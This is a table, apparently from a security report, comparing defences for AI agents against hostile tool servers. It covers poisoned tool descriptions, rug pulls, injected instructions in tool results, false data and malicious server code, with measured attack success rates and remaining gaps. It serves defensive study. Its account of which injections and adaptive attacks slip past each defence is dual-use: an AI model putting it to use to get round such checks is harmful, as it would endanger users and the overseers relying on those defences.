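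| Defence | Hostile-server case it addresses | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed definitions (ETDI) | An impostor, or an intruder without the signing key | The design itself, since only the key's holder can sign | A hostile provider can sign hostile text |
| Fingerprints and re-approval | A rug pull in tool descriptions | Would detect a change like that in Deadbugz | Misses changed results, and relies on the user's review |
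| User approval | A harmful call with visibly wrong arguments | Interviews and overall approval rates, which don't show how many harmful calls people refuse | Inattention, and details the dialog doesn't show |
| Description scanner | Poisoned descriptions | Rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios | Missed some of the most effective attacks |
| Trained resistance | Injected instructions in descriptions or results | 0.4% attack success for Claude Fable 5 in Shaikh and Montaruli's test | False data, and repeated attempts by an adaptive attacker |
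| Detectors | Injected instructions in results | PIGuard stopped every fixed AgentDojo attack in tests by Ma and colleagues | Adaptive attacks succeeded 15.4% to 49.4% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, depending on the detector, and some detectors greatly reduced the tasks completed |
| Limits on tool calls (Progent, PACE) | A misled agent that tries something outside its task | At most 7.7% adaptive success against Progent on AgentDojo | Poisoned descriptions, and harm within the permissions |
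| Fixed plan (CaMeL) | Results that try to add new actions | At most 1.8% attack success across five models | Large loss of completed tasks, and a plan that relies on honest descriptions |
| Taint tracking (FIDES, Flowsh, ROPE) | Untrusted data that influences a sensitive action | None of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh when nobody could approve exceptions | Wrong labels, careless approvals and false data with a correct label |
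| Sandbox for a local server | Malicious code in the server | A sandbox around a whole agent blocked four of five attacks on files, settings and credentials | Misuse of access the server needs, as with postmark-mcp |
| Check against independent records | False data in a reply | One model with a verification tool adopted none of 96 false codes | Needs a record that the server can't alter |
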